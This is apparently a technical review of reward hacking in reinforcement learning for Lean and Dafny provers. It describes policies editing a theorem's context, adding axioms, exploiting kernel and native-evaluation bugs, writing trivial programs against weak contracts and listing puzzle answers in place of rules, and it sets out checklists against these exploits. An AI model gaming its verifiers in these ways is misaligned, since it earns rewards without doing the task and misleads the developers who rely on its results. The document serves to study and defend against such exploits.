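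The model does this more often than the three known cases suggest. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7B version on 659 PutnamBench problems with the newer Lean 4.15.0. They compared ordinary sampling with a tree search that uses Lean's verdicts to decide which proof plans to pursue. They then listed the axioms of every proof that compiled and passed a scan for placeholders, and removed the proofs that still depended on a placeholder.

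| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of samples added one genuine solution and four false ones. The tree search found more of both. With 128 attempts, the share of solutions that were false was about the same for the two methods (44% and 43%), so the search doesn't seem to have favoured the exploit. The same audit found no such false proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover.

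### Cheating by changing the context of a theorem

A much larger failure occurred while the Chinese company Meituan was training a 560-billion-parameter model. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs surged around step 80. The reward required only that Lean report no errors and that the text of the target theorem stay the same. The policy could edit everything around the theorem, including imports, definitions and helper lemmas.

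The team wrote a program that converts a Lean file into a tree showing its structure, compares the tree with the original statement and looks for forbidden components. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. The table compares a model that had learned to cheat with the repaired one on 1,024 training problems.

| Requirement | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
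|---|---|---|
| Lean reports no errors | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The structural check also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the proofs that met the old requirements, 71% failed the structural check. The repaired model scored lower under the old reward but produced many more valid proofs. Still, 29% of its proofs that met the old requirements failed the structural check. The model may have kept some behavior learned before step 80, by which time the surge had begun, or the check may reject some real proofs.

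Being able to edit the context let the policy cheat in various ways. Tricks of this sort can be grouped by what the policy tampers with, and each group calls for a different check:

| What the policy does | Example | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the statement | It adds a condition that makes the theorem easy | Compare the proved statement with a trusted copy |
| Adds assumptions | It declares the hard step to be an axiom | Permit only a fixed list of axioms |
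| Redefines terms | It keeps the wording but gives a symbol in it a new meaning | Compare the definitions behind the statement as well as its text |
| Alters the syntax | It introduces notation that makes Lean read the theorem differently | Forbid such commands, or compare statements after Lean has processed them |
| Stops the checking | It makes Lean skip the kernel or end before reaching the theorem | Require the named theorem to be present, and replay its proof through the kernel |

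Comparing text alone misses redefined terms and altered syntax, since the theorem looks the same. In a forum discussion in May 2025, Rute called for a tool that compares a proof with a trusted reference and can't be fooled by tactics or other code in the submission. The tool could reject a few valid proofs that it didn't support, but it should never accept a false one. That is also sensible for a training reward, because a policy can often work around false negatives.

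Comparator, which the Lean Language Reference calls the gold standard, now does most of this checking. The developer writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the policy's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. Its documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, shows settings for choosing the permitted axioms and adding a second checker, which is switched off in the example. Reservoir also lists SafeVerify, a similar tool that compares a submission with a target file, replays the proofs and permits only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

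A system can achieve strong results under strict checking. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) froze each file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so their system could write only the proof. They counted a proof only if Comparator accepted it, regardless of what Lean had reported during the search. The system still proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems. However, Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses the intended problem.

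### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the trick worked because two ways of evaluating a function gave different results.

Lean can evaluate a function by following its logical definition step by step. It can also run a faster compiled version and add an axiom stating that the result is right. The Lean documentation calls this native evaluation. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the definition gave an empty text on an extreme input, while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

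The kernel correctly checked every step that followed from the axioms, but it could not check the compiler's result. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 contained the fault, which Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The Lean developers merged a fix for part of it about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

The list of axioms exposed the trick immediately, because it contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that came from native evaluation. A script that searched for the names of known bad axioms could have missed the fourth. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of another checking tool, notes that Lean changed how it names these axioms in version 4.29. It also advises against permitting them by a name pattern when the code is untrusted, because an adversary could give a false axiom a matching name. Checking against a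 list of permitted axioms avoids both problems.

Few published proofs seem to depend on the compiler. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited all 635 MiniF2F proofs released for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained a placeholder or an invented axiom. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed under the strictest rule. The other eleven may well be correct, but they used native evaluation, so anyone who accepts them has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

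This result is hard to reconcile with Rute's report of a faulty DeepSeek proof in the same collection. DeepSeek may have withdrawn that proof before the audit, or the audit may have missed it. Either way, a clean set of published proofs is weak evidence of what a policy does during training, when it submits far more attempts and nobody selects the best ones. Yang and colleagues also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just the benchmark's statements with placeholders, so nobody could audit them.

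### Faults in the kernel itself

The kernel also had faults in 2026. In July, the release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, so the fault didn't affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no placeholders, but the kernel accepted it because of a missing check on one kind of nested data type, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. According to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), this fault could be exploited even through Comparator.

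The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda made the check that the kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had a second, unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. An up-to-date version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. A second checker therefore helps most when its developers write it independently. For much the same reason, a second language model is a poor check on a judge whose blind spots it shares.

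The Lean team fixed the fault within an hour of the report, then looked for others. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) list five faults that could have let a false proof through, including the two from July. Two of the five affected Comparator when it ran without a second checker. Developers can now compare checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, which tests them on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject. Nanoda correctly rejects all 97 proofs in the second group, but the tests can cover only the kinds of fault that people have thought of.

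### Can a proof assistant withstand a policy that looks for faults?

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post from early 2026, argues that developers trust proof assistants too much. An AI system may add a convenient axiom that its user would not have accepted. The proof assistant ACL2 has a command that makes the user responsible for soundness, and the post uses it to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had recorded 83 reports of proofs of a contradiction, nine of them still open.

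One reader replied that Lean is much closer to robust than the other systems a developer might train against, and that its weaknesses come from a lack of effort, not from any fundamental difficulty. The reader knew of no holes in the kernel, but the July faults showed that it had some. Still, Comparator and the rapid repairs support the broader point that engineering can close many of the gaps.

Max and Thomas, the two practitioners who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether an AI will produce a flawed proof that is hard to detect. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine it need 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or a fault in Lean.

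Max expects this to happen because laboratories have strong commercial reasons to train on Lean and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He suspects that it may have happened already, since it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the faults it reported to the Lean developers or found some through reward hacking. Thomas also expects more faults and more cheating, but thinks that experts would notice. Code that subverts Lean has to use distinctive commands, and it tends to break when someone inspects it in another way. For example, writing out the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean text and reading it back in produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof.

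Thomas's argument is more reassuring for published theorems than for training. During training, nobody spends two days checking each proof, and a policy could earn thousands of rewards from a fault before anyone did the hour of expert checking needed to spot it. Thomas notes that some of the inspections could run automatically, but a policy could then learn to pass them. Both authors warn that a model trained to defeat the kernel and its monitors might also be good at deceiving people.

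Lean still has two advantages over an LLM judge. First, when someone finds a fault, Lean's developers can usually correct the exact rule that failed, and anyone who saved the rewarded proofs can recheck them with the corrected version. Judges retrained on bad responses still accepted new ones. Second, training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it, which is probably rare for kernel faults as intricate as the Collatz one. That fault could be reached only through code that extends Lean itself. Rejecting every output that contains such code would probably make kernel exploits much rarer, and it would reject only a few valid proofs because ordinary proofs rarely need it.

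### A checklist for a Lean reward

1. Freeze the statement. Keep the theorem and every definition it uses in a file that the policy can't change. Let the policy write only the proof, and compare what Lean finally proved with the trusted file.
2. Permit only named axioms. List the axioms that the theorem depends on and accept only the three standard ones. Treat a missing theorem as a failure.
3. Recheck the proof with the kernel. Export the finished proof as data and replay it in a fresh process that runs none of the policy's code.
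4. Run a second checker. Choose one whose authors wrote it independently, keep both checkers up to date, and give no reward if they disagree.
5. Isolate the execution. Build each output in a sandbox, and run the comparison and the kernel recheck outside it. Starting afresh for every output is slow. In Ganguly and colleagues' system, loading Lean's libraries takes tens of seconds, while a process that has already loaded them handles a request in about 0.2 seconds. A developer can use the fast process, itself in a sandbox, to discard failed attempts and save the full procedure for outputs that would otherwise earn a reward.

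## Writing a specification that cannot be met trivially

A developer who follows that checklist can trust that every rewarded output satisfies the specification. That helps little if an output can satisfy the specification without doing the task. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem as specification adequacy.

### A training run on weak contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes what inadequate specifications did to a training run. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks. Each prompt gave a description in English, a Dafny contract and an empty method to fill in. The policy wrote eight programs per task, and a version of GRPO reinforced them according to this reward:

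| Program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles and verifies | 1.0 |
| Compiles but doesn't verify | 0.1 |
| Doesn't compile, changes the contract or switches off verification | 0 |

On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then slipped to 0.539 by the end. The thesis's abstract gives the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these are not pass rates, because programs that merely compile also contribute. If every failed program compiled, the share p that verified would satisfy

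p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.581

which gives p = 0.534. The true pass rate at step 430 was therefore between 53% and 58%. That is suspiciously high for a 7B model with one attempt per task, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 36.9% of a similar set of tasks in five attempts.

Tan then read the outputs for five held-out prompts, logged at each checkpoint. The programs had become short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the policy's whole solution was a single line. With the names changed, the program reads:

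```
method Pack(x: int, y: int, items: seq<int>) returns (z: int)
  requires Allowed(x, y, items)
  ensures z >= 0
{
  z := 0;
}
```

The program ignores its inputs. Zero is nonnegative, however, and the contract requires nothing else, so Dafny is right to verify it.

In another task, about the area of a farm, the prompt supplied a function that computes the answer. Again with the names changed:

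```
function AreaLeft(x: int, y: int): int
  requires ValidSides(x, y)
{ x * y - x - y + 1 }

method Farm(x: int, y: int) returns (z: int)
  requires ValidSides(x, y)
  ensures z == AreaLeft(x, y) && z >= 0
{
  z := AreaLeft(x, y);
}
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but the farm program, unlike the cowbell program, returns the right answer for every valid input if the supplied function is correct. A designer who only wants correct programs has no reason to refuse the reward. But the task gives the policy no practice in finding an algorithm. Declaring the function as ghost code, which Dafny uses in proofs but never runs, would prevent the direct call. The policy could still copy a one-line formula like this one, but it would have to find an algorithm if the function described the answer without giving a way to compute it.

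Five prompts can't show how much of the reward came from such tasks.

### Why a small reward for compiling can mislead

The 0.1 for a program that compiles looks too small to matter, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one program in a group of eight compiles, none verifies, and the other seven earn nothing. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation 0.033, so the program that compiles has an advantage of

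(0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 = 2.65

A verified program among seven worthless ones would have the same advantage as one that only compiles would in its place. On tasks where every proof fails, training therefore pushes as hard towards code that compiles as it would otherwise push towards code that verifies. Tan saw the policy settle into templates that were valid Dafny, even when they didn't verify. If one program in the group verifies and the other seven only compile, training instead pushes away from those seven, each of which has an advantage of −0.38.

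Dropping partial credit would leave the policy with nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) awards it for progress on the proof. Dafny has to prove a set of separate facts about each program, called proof obligations, and when it rejects a program it lists the ones that failed. A partial proof scores between 0 and 1, according to the weighted share of obligations it meets, and a complete one scores between 2 and 3. A program that changes the contract scores at most 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2.

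The researchers count the obligations before the policy starts, so it can't improve its score by adding easy ones. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of programs that verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. An otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. The scheme still takes the contract as given, so it would give a full score to the program that returns zero.

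### Filtering the tasks

Tan then removed bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the description, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept 1,149 tasks that were not trivial and had fairly faithful contracts, even if they leaked some of the solution. The filter removed 71% of the tasks that came from APPS, the source used in the first run, and 42% of the rest.

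Tan then retrained the 7B model on the filtered tasks, and later trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model had up to four attempts at each task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for succeeding on attempt t was 0.75^(t − 1), so earlier successes earned more.

| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original tasks | Average reward | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
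| 7B, filtered tasks | Average reward | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| 30B, filtered tasks, up to four attempts | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The abstract says multi-turn training raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the table shows that these numbers come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7B model's final average reward, which includes partial credit, so a policy would earn the same 0.097 if 97% of its programs compiled and none verified. The fair comparison is the 30B model's rise from 5.4% to 31.1%, which is also a larger gain. Elsewhere in the thesis, Tan acknowledges that comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of multi-turn feedback.

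The extra attempts seem to have contributed little. In a logged sample of 320 held-out runs, 90 ended with a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first attempt. After a failure, the policy often submitted an almost empty program instead of repairing the proof.

The low rewards on filtered tasks suggest that easy contracts had inflated the first result, although the prompt format and the mix of tasks also changed. A single language model judged whether the remaining contracts were adequate.

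### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A specification can also be weak because it covers only the examples in the prompt. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the model's rule reproduces the labels given in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers ("train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound") without finding any rule. Some outputs disguised the list as a rule, for instance by calling a train eastbound if it has any of several individually named cars.

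One remedy is to check the same output again on an equivalent puzzle. A program renames every train and car but keeps their colours, lengths and other properties. A rule about red cars still produces the right labels, while a list of old names matches nothing. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one on 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest. On those 250, about 77% of its answers passed the ordinary check, but only 3% passed the renamed one. GPT-5 passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one on only 4 puzzles. GPT-5 mini did so on none at its lowest reasoning setting and on more than 80 at its highest.

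The researchers attribute the behaviour to RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never showed it. This comparison is weak evidence, since OpenAI's training methods are only partly known and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR never showed it either. Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the checker used the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero, as expected when listing names earns no reward.

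Renaming catches only tricks that depend on names. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of properties. This description would still pass after renaming, but it would not be a general rule. Testing the output on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would catch many such answers.

### Strengthening a contract one clause at a time

A contract for a method that returns the largest number in a list can easily be too weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example with four wrong outputs. Three are for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]: 14 (the sum), 100 (an arbitrary large number) and 3 (an element that isn't the largest). The fourth is 99 for an empty list, where the method should return −1.

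A natural first attempt requires a nonempty list and a result at least as large as every element:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

This rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. Requiring only that the result be an element of the list has the opposite weakness, because it rejects 14 and 100 but accepts 3. The contract needs both clauses. It also has to cover the empty list, which the precondition currently excludes:

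```
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

| Contract | 14 | 100 | 3 | 99 for an empty list | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0 of 4 |
| Nonempty list; at least every element | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | 1 of 4 |
| Nonempty list; is an element | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | 2 of 4 |
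| Both clauses, nothing about the result for an empty list | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | 3 of 4 |
| Both clauses and −1 for an empty list | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4 of 4 |

We can prove that the last contract rejects every wrong output, not just the four above, by showing that it allows exactly one result for each list. Suppose that m and m′ both satisfy the contract for the same nonempty list. Since m′ is at least as large as every element and m is an element, m′ ≥ m. By the same reasoning m ≥ m′, so the two are equal. For an empty list, the contract requires −1.

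The example suggests that a developer can measure a contract's strength by comparing it with a trusted contract, counting the wrong outputs it rejects, or trying to prove that it determines the result.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

A contract's strength matters most when the policy writes it. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add contracts to finished Dafny programs. When the reward required only that the contract compile and verify, the models learned to leave out anything hard to prove and to write clauses such as "ensures 11 > 10".

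To prevent this, they added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. Dafny has to prove two implications:

1. The reference precondition implies the new one, so the new contract covers at least the same inputs.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

If the reference requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, a contract that also requires the result to be an element passes, because it implies the reference. If the roles are reversed, the weaker contract fails because it does not imply the stronger one. The requirement to verify is still necessary, because an impossible postcondition would imply any reference.

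The table shows results for their 14B model. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of verified contracts that are at least as strong as the reference.

| Training | Contract verifies | At least as strong as the reference | Share of verified contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| Reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

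With a reward only for verifying, a 0.5B model scored 92.8%, slightly higher than the 14B model. Similar scores from models of such different sizes suggest that writing contracts that verify had become too easy to measure ability.

This approach is limited by the quality of its references, and a language model wrote the ones in this experiment. The reward also stops increasing once a contract matches its reference. The SpecRL paper examines a reference for a method that searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference requires a matching item to exist if the method returns true but requires nothing if it returns false, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. A model trained with the reference-based reward earned full credit by adding a clause that covered only the first item in the list.

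### Rewarding the rejection of wrong outputs

SpecRL replaces the comparison with tests like the four for the maximum. A language model proposes inputs for a finished program, usually five. Running the program gives the correct outputs, and the language model then suggests about three plausible wrong outputs for each input. The reward has four parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains Dafny code | 0.05 |
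| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies against the new contract | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

Each part of the reward counts only if the output meets all the earlier conditions. A verified contract that rejects one of the four wrong outputs earns 0.625, and one that rejects three earns 0.875. A reward for verification alone would give both the same score. An output with obviously empty clauses, an altered program or unproved assumptions earns nothing. In the search example, the reference rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs, and the contract produced under the reference-based reward rejected 5. SpecRL's contract rejected all 8 because it required the method to return true exactly when a match exists.

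The SpecRL researchers compared the two rewards on 232 harder programs that they had not used in training, with eight attempts per program:

| 7B model | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The abstract reports gains of 50% and 26% relative to the starting values. In absolute terms, SpecRL verified 39 programs, compared with 33 for the reference-based reward and 26 before training. That is only six more than the reference-based reward, but SpecRL also rejected more wrong outputs at all four model sizes tested.

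A contract can also be too strict. If no output satisfies it, it rejects the right output along with every wrong one. Removing the verification requirement for a 1.5B model raised the share of wrong outputs rejected with one attempt from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before any reinforcement learning. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore scores a contract separately on accepting right outputs, where the contract "ensures true" gets a perfect score, and on rejecting wrong ones.

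A developer who rewards programs rather than contracts can use the same tests to screen tasks before training. Generating 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250. The method needs a correct program for each task and a contract that a computer can evaluate on concrete values. A contract that passes every test may still accept a wrong output that the tests don't include.

### Proving that a contract determines the result

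*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) replaces such estimates with proofs. In the paper, a contract is strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

To prove that a contract is strong, their tool writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then runs Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny checks a method call using only the method's contract, not its code, so a successful proof shows that the contract alone determines the result, as in the argument about m and m′.

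If the proof fails, the contract may still be strong, so the tool looks for evidence that it is weak. It alters the program in many ways, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them and the original on the same inputs until two outputs differ. One contract, for a method that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder, required only a nonnegative result. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462, but a version that always returned 0 also verified, which is the same flaw as in Cowbell Packing.

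The tool settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically. The researchers completed four more by hand and used an AI agent for the other 336, at about $0.27 each. Dafny and a separate validation program recheck the evidence, so nobody has to trust the agent. Of the contracts, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong.

That proportion is a poor guide to contracts in general, because most of the sample came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was asked to write both a weak and a strong contract for each problem. The accuracy of the labels is more informative. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong were weak. In a second collection, Dafny-Synthesis, people had labelled the contracts, and about one in ten of those they labelled strong were weak. A filter that relies on ratings, as Tan's did, may therefore let many weak contracts through.

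The share of altered programs that a contract rejects is a less reliable guide. *MutDafny* (2025) found that contracts rejected 82% of altered programs on average. Of 284 accepted programs it examined, 157 behaved exactly like the original and only 77 pointed to a weakness. The result also depends on how the programs are altered. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that about a fifth of the contracts that looked complete under one way of generating faulty programs failed under another. As with LLM judges, a high average rejection rate gives little protection if the policy can find one useless program that the contract accepts.

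The most obvious useless program returns only default values, such as zero or an empty list, and it is also the quickest to test. In a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, Silva and colleagues proved 296 contracts weak just by substituting such a program. A Dafny reward based on any of those contracts would give it full marks. A developer can run this check on every task before training and reserve the slower search for contracts that pass.

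A contract that is weak in this sense can still be good. If a method may return any position at which a number occurs in a list, a good contract has to allow several answers. The tool would classify it as weak, but it would also show two programs with different outputs, and a person could see that both are right. A strong contract also doesn't guarantee a good task. The farm contract determines its result completely but gives the solution away. In Dafny-Synthesis, Silva and colleagues found a contract that allowed exactly one result for every input, but not the one the task description called for.

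## Checking that the formal statement means what the task meant

A formal verifier cannot detect on its own that a specification describes the wrong task. Lean can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but it can't compare a formal statement with a task written in English until someone translates the task, and that translation is what needs checking. Proving it equivalent to a second translation doesn't show that it is correct, because both may contain the same mistake. A person or a language model still has to read the English and the formal statement and decide whether they agree.

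Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it means what the original task meant, and they call automatic translation into a formal language autoformalization. Training takes thousands of tasks, and few come with formal statements, so developers often depend on autoformalization. The policy wastes some attempts if a mistranslation makes a task impossible, and earns rewards without solving the original problem if it makes the task trivial.

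### How a translation goes wrong

Consider this task: "Let a and b be positive whole numbers. Prove that a/b + b/a − 2 is never negative." A faithful Lean version is:

```
theorem ratio_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    (a : ℝ) / b + (b : ℝ) / a - 2 ≥ 0
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The two ℝ marks make Lean calculate with real numbers. The proof takes a little algebra, since the expression equals (a − b)²/(ab). Small slips produce very different theorems, and Lean accepts each of them as a well-formed statement:

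| Slip | Result |
|---|---|
| Omitting both ℝ marks | Lean calculates with natural numbers, where 1 − 2 = 0. No value can be negative, so the theorem is trivial. |
| Omitting the condition ha | Now a can be 0. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so a = 0 and b = 1 give 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, and the theorem is false. |
| Writing b < 0 instead of 0 < b | No natural number is less than 0. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the theorem is trivial. |

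Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026) searched five widely used Lean benchmarks for such slips. Their programs flag risky patterns, such as a division, and then try to prove that the risk can't arise, for instance because the divisor is never zero. The programs report a finding only if that proof fails. Across 10,318 statements, they reported 4,833 findings, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 risky subtractions. For 398 of the findings, the programs proved that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample or by showing that the hypotheses contradict each other.

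These numbers are not error rates. The 10,318 statements come from 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so many problems appear several times. Half of the 398 proved faults were axioms in one collection, ProverBench. Many of the other findings were false alarms, and a language model that reviewed the ProverBench warnings dismissed about a third of them.

The faults distort benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proved faults. Of two provers that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Scores fell when other researchers repaired ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original exercises. Weakened statements are the dangerous ones in training, because a model can be rewarded for proving them without solving the intended problem.

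Programs that look for risky arithmetic can't find most mistranslations. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, whose maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations. In 48% of these, the translator misrepresented the text, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean handles numbers and other objects. In 13%, the prose was incomplete or wrong.

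A formal statement can also fail to match the task because the library defines a term differently. One exercise in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) is to prove that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in Lean but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false.

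### An open problem solved in an easier version

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It wrote the proof in Lean without human help. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the Lean statement was correct.

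Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, then explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that the problem followed from a known result because Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

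The sources disagree about where the error was. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. According to *Formal Conjectures*, which supplied the statement, the Lean version contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Bloom also considered the Lean version faithful to a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. So the error was probably in the prose statement of the problem. A policy in training would earn the full reward for the easier problem either way.

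In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 353 Erdős problems. Two of the problems used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent found proofs for both under one meaning, and these showed that the problems needed a different one. After the correction, the agent solved the intended versions too.

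### Why hard tasks suffer most

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements (5%) have a trivial proof because of a mistranslation, and that the policy finds all 50 of these proofs. The other 950 statements are faithful. The share of false rewards then depends on how many of the faithful ones the policy can solve:

| Share of faithful tasks solved | Genuine rewards | False rewards | Share of rewards that are false |
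|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 50 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 3% | about 29 | 50 | 64% |

The 3% is realistic for very hard problems, because it is what GPT-6 Astra scored on the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom).

The 5% is an assumption. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful, but seven of these were at least as hard as intended and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, and at most two had a trivial proof. At a rate of 2%, false rewards would make up 17% of all rewards if the solve rate were 10%, and 3% if it were 60%. *h1* (2026) lists eight proved targets from the same collection, two of which had to be corrected first. People had reviewed the statements in this collection, so unreviewed machine translations are probably worse.

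GRPO makes the problem worse because it strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task. A policy that finds a few trivial proofs by chance may learn to look for contradictory hypotheses before trying to prove anything.

### Asking language models to compare the texts

The most direct check is to have a language model compare the task with its formal statement. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation only if it compiles in Lean and two models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They tested this rule on 59 of Aristotle's translations of university-level mathematics, which three people also judged. The rule's verdict matched the human majority's on 54 (91.5%).

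The 91.5% agreement somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because it includes six of the 59 translations that didn't compile, which Lean rejected without the judges' help. Of the 53 that compiled, people considered 47 faithful, and the judges accepted 44 of those. People considered the other six unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of them, though one was debatable because one reviewer thought it faithful. A false positive rate based on six examples is very uncertain, but it could be far higher than the 91.5% agreement suggests.

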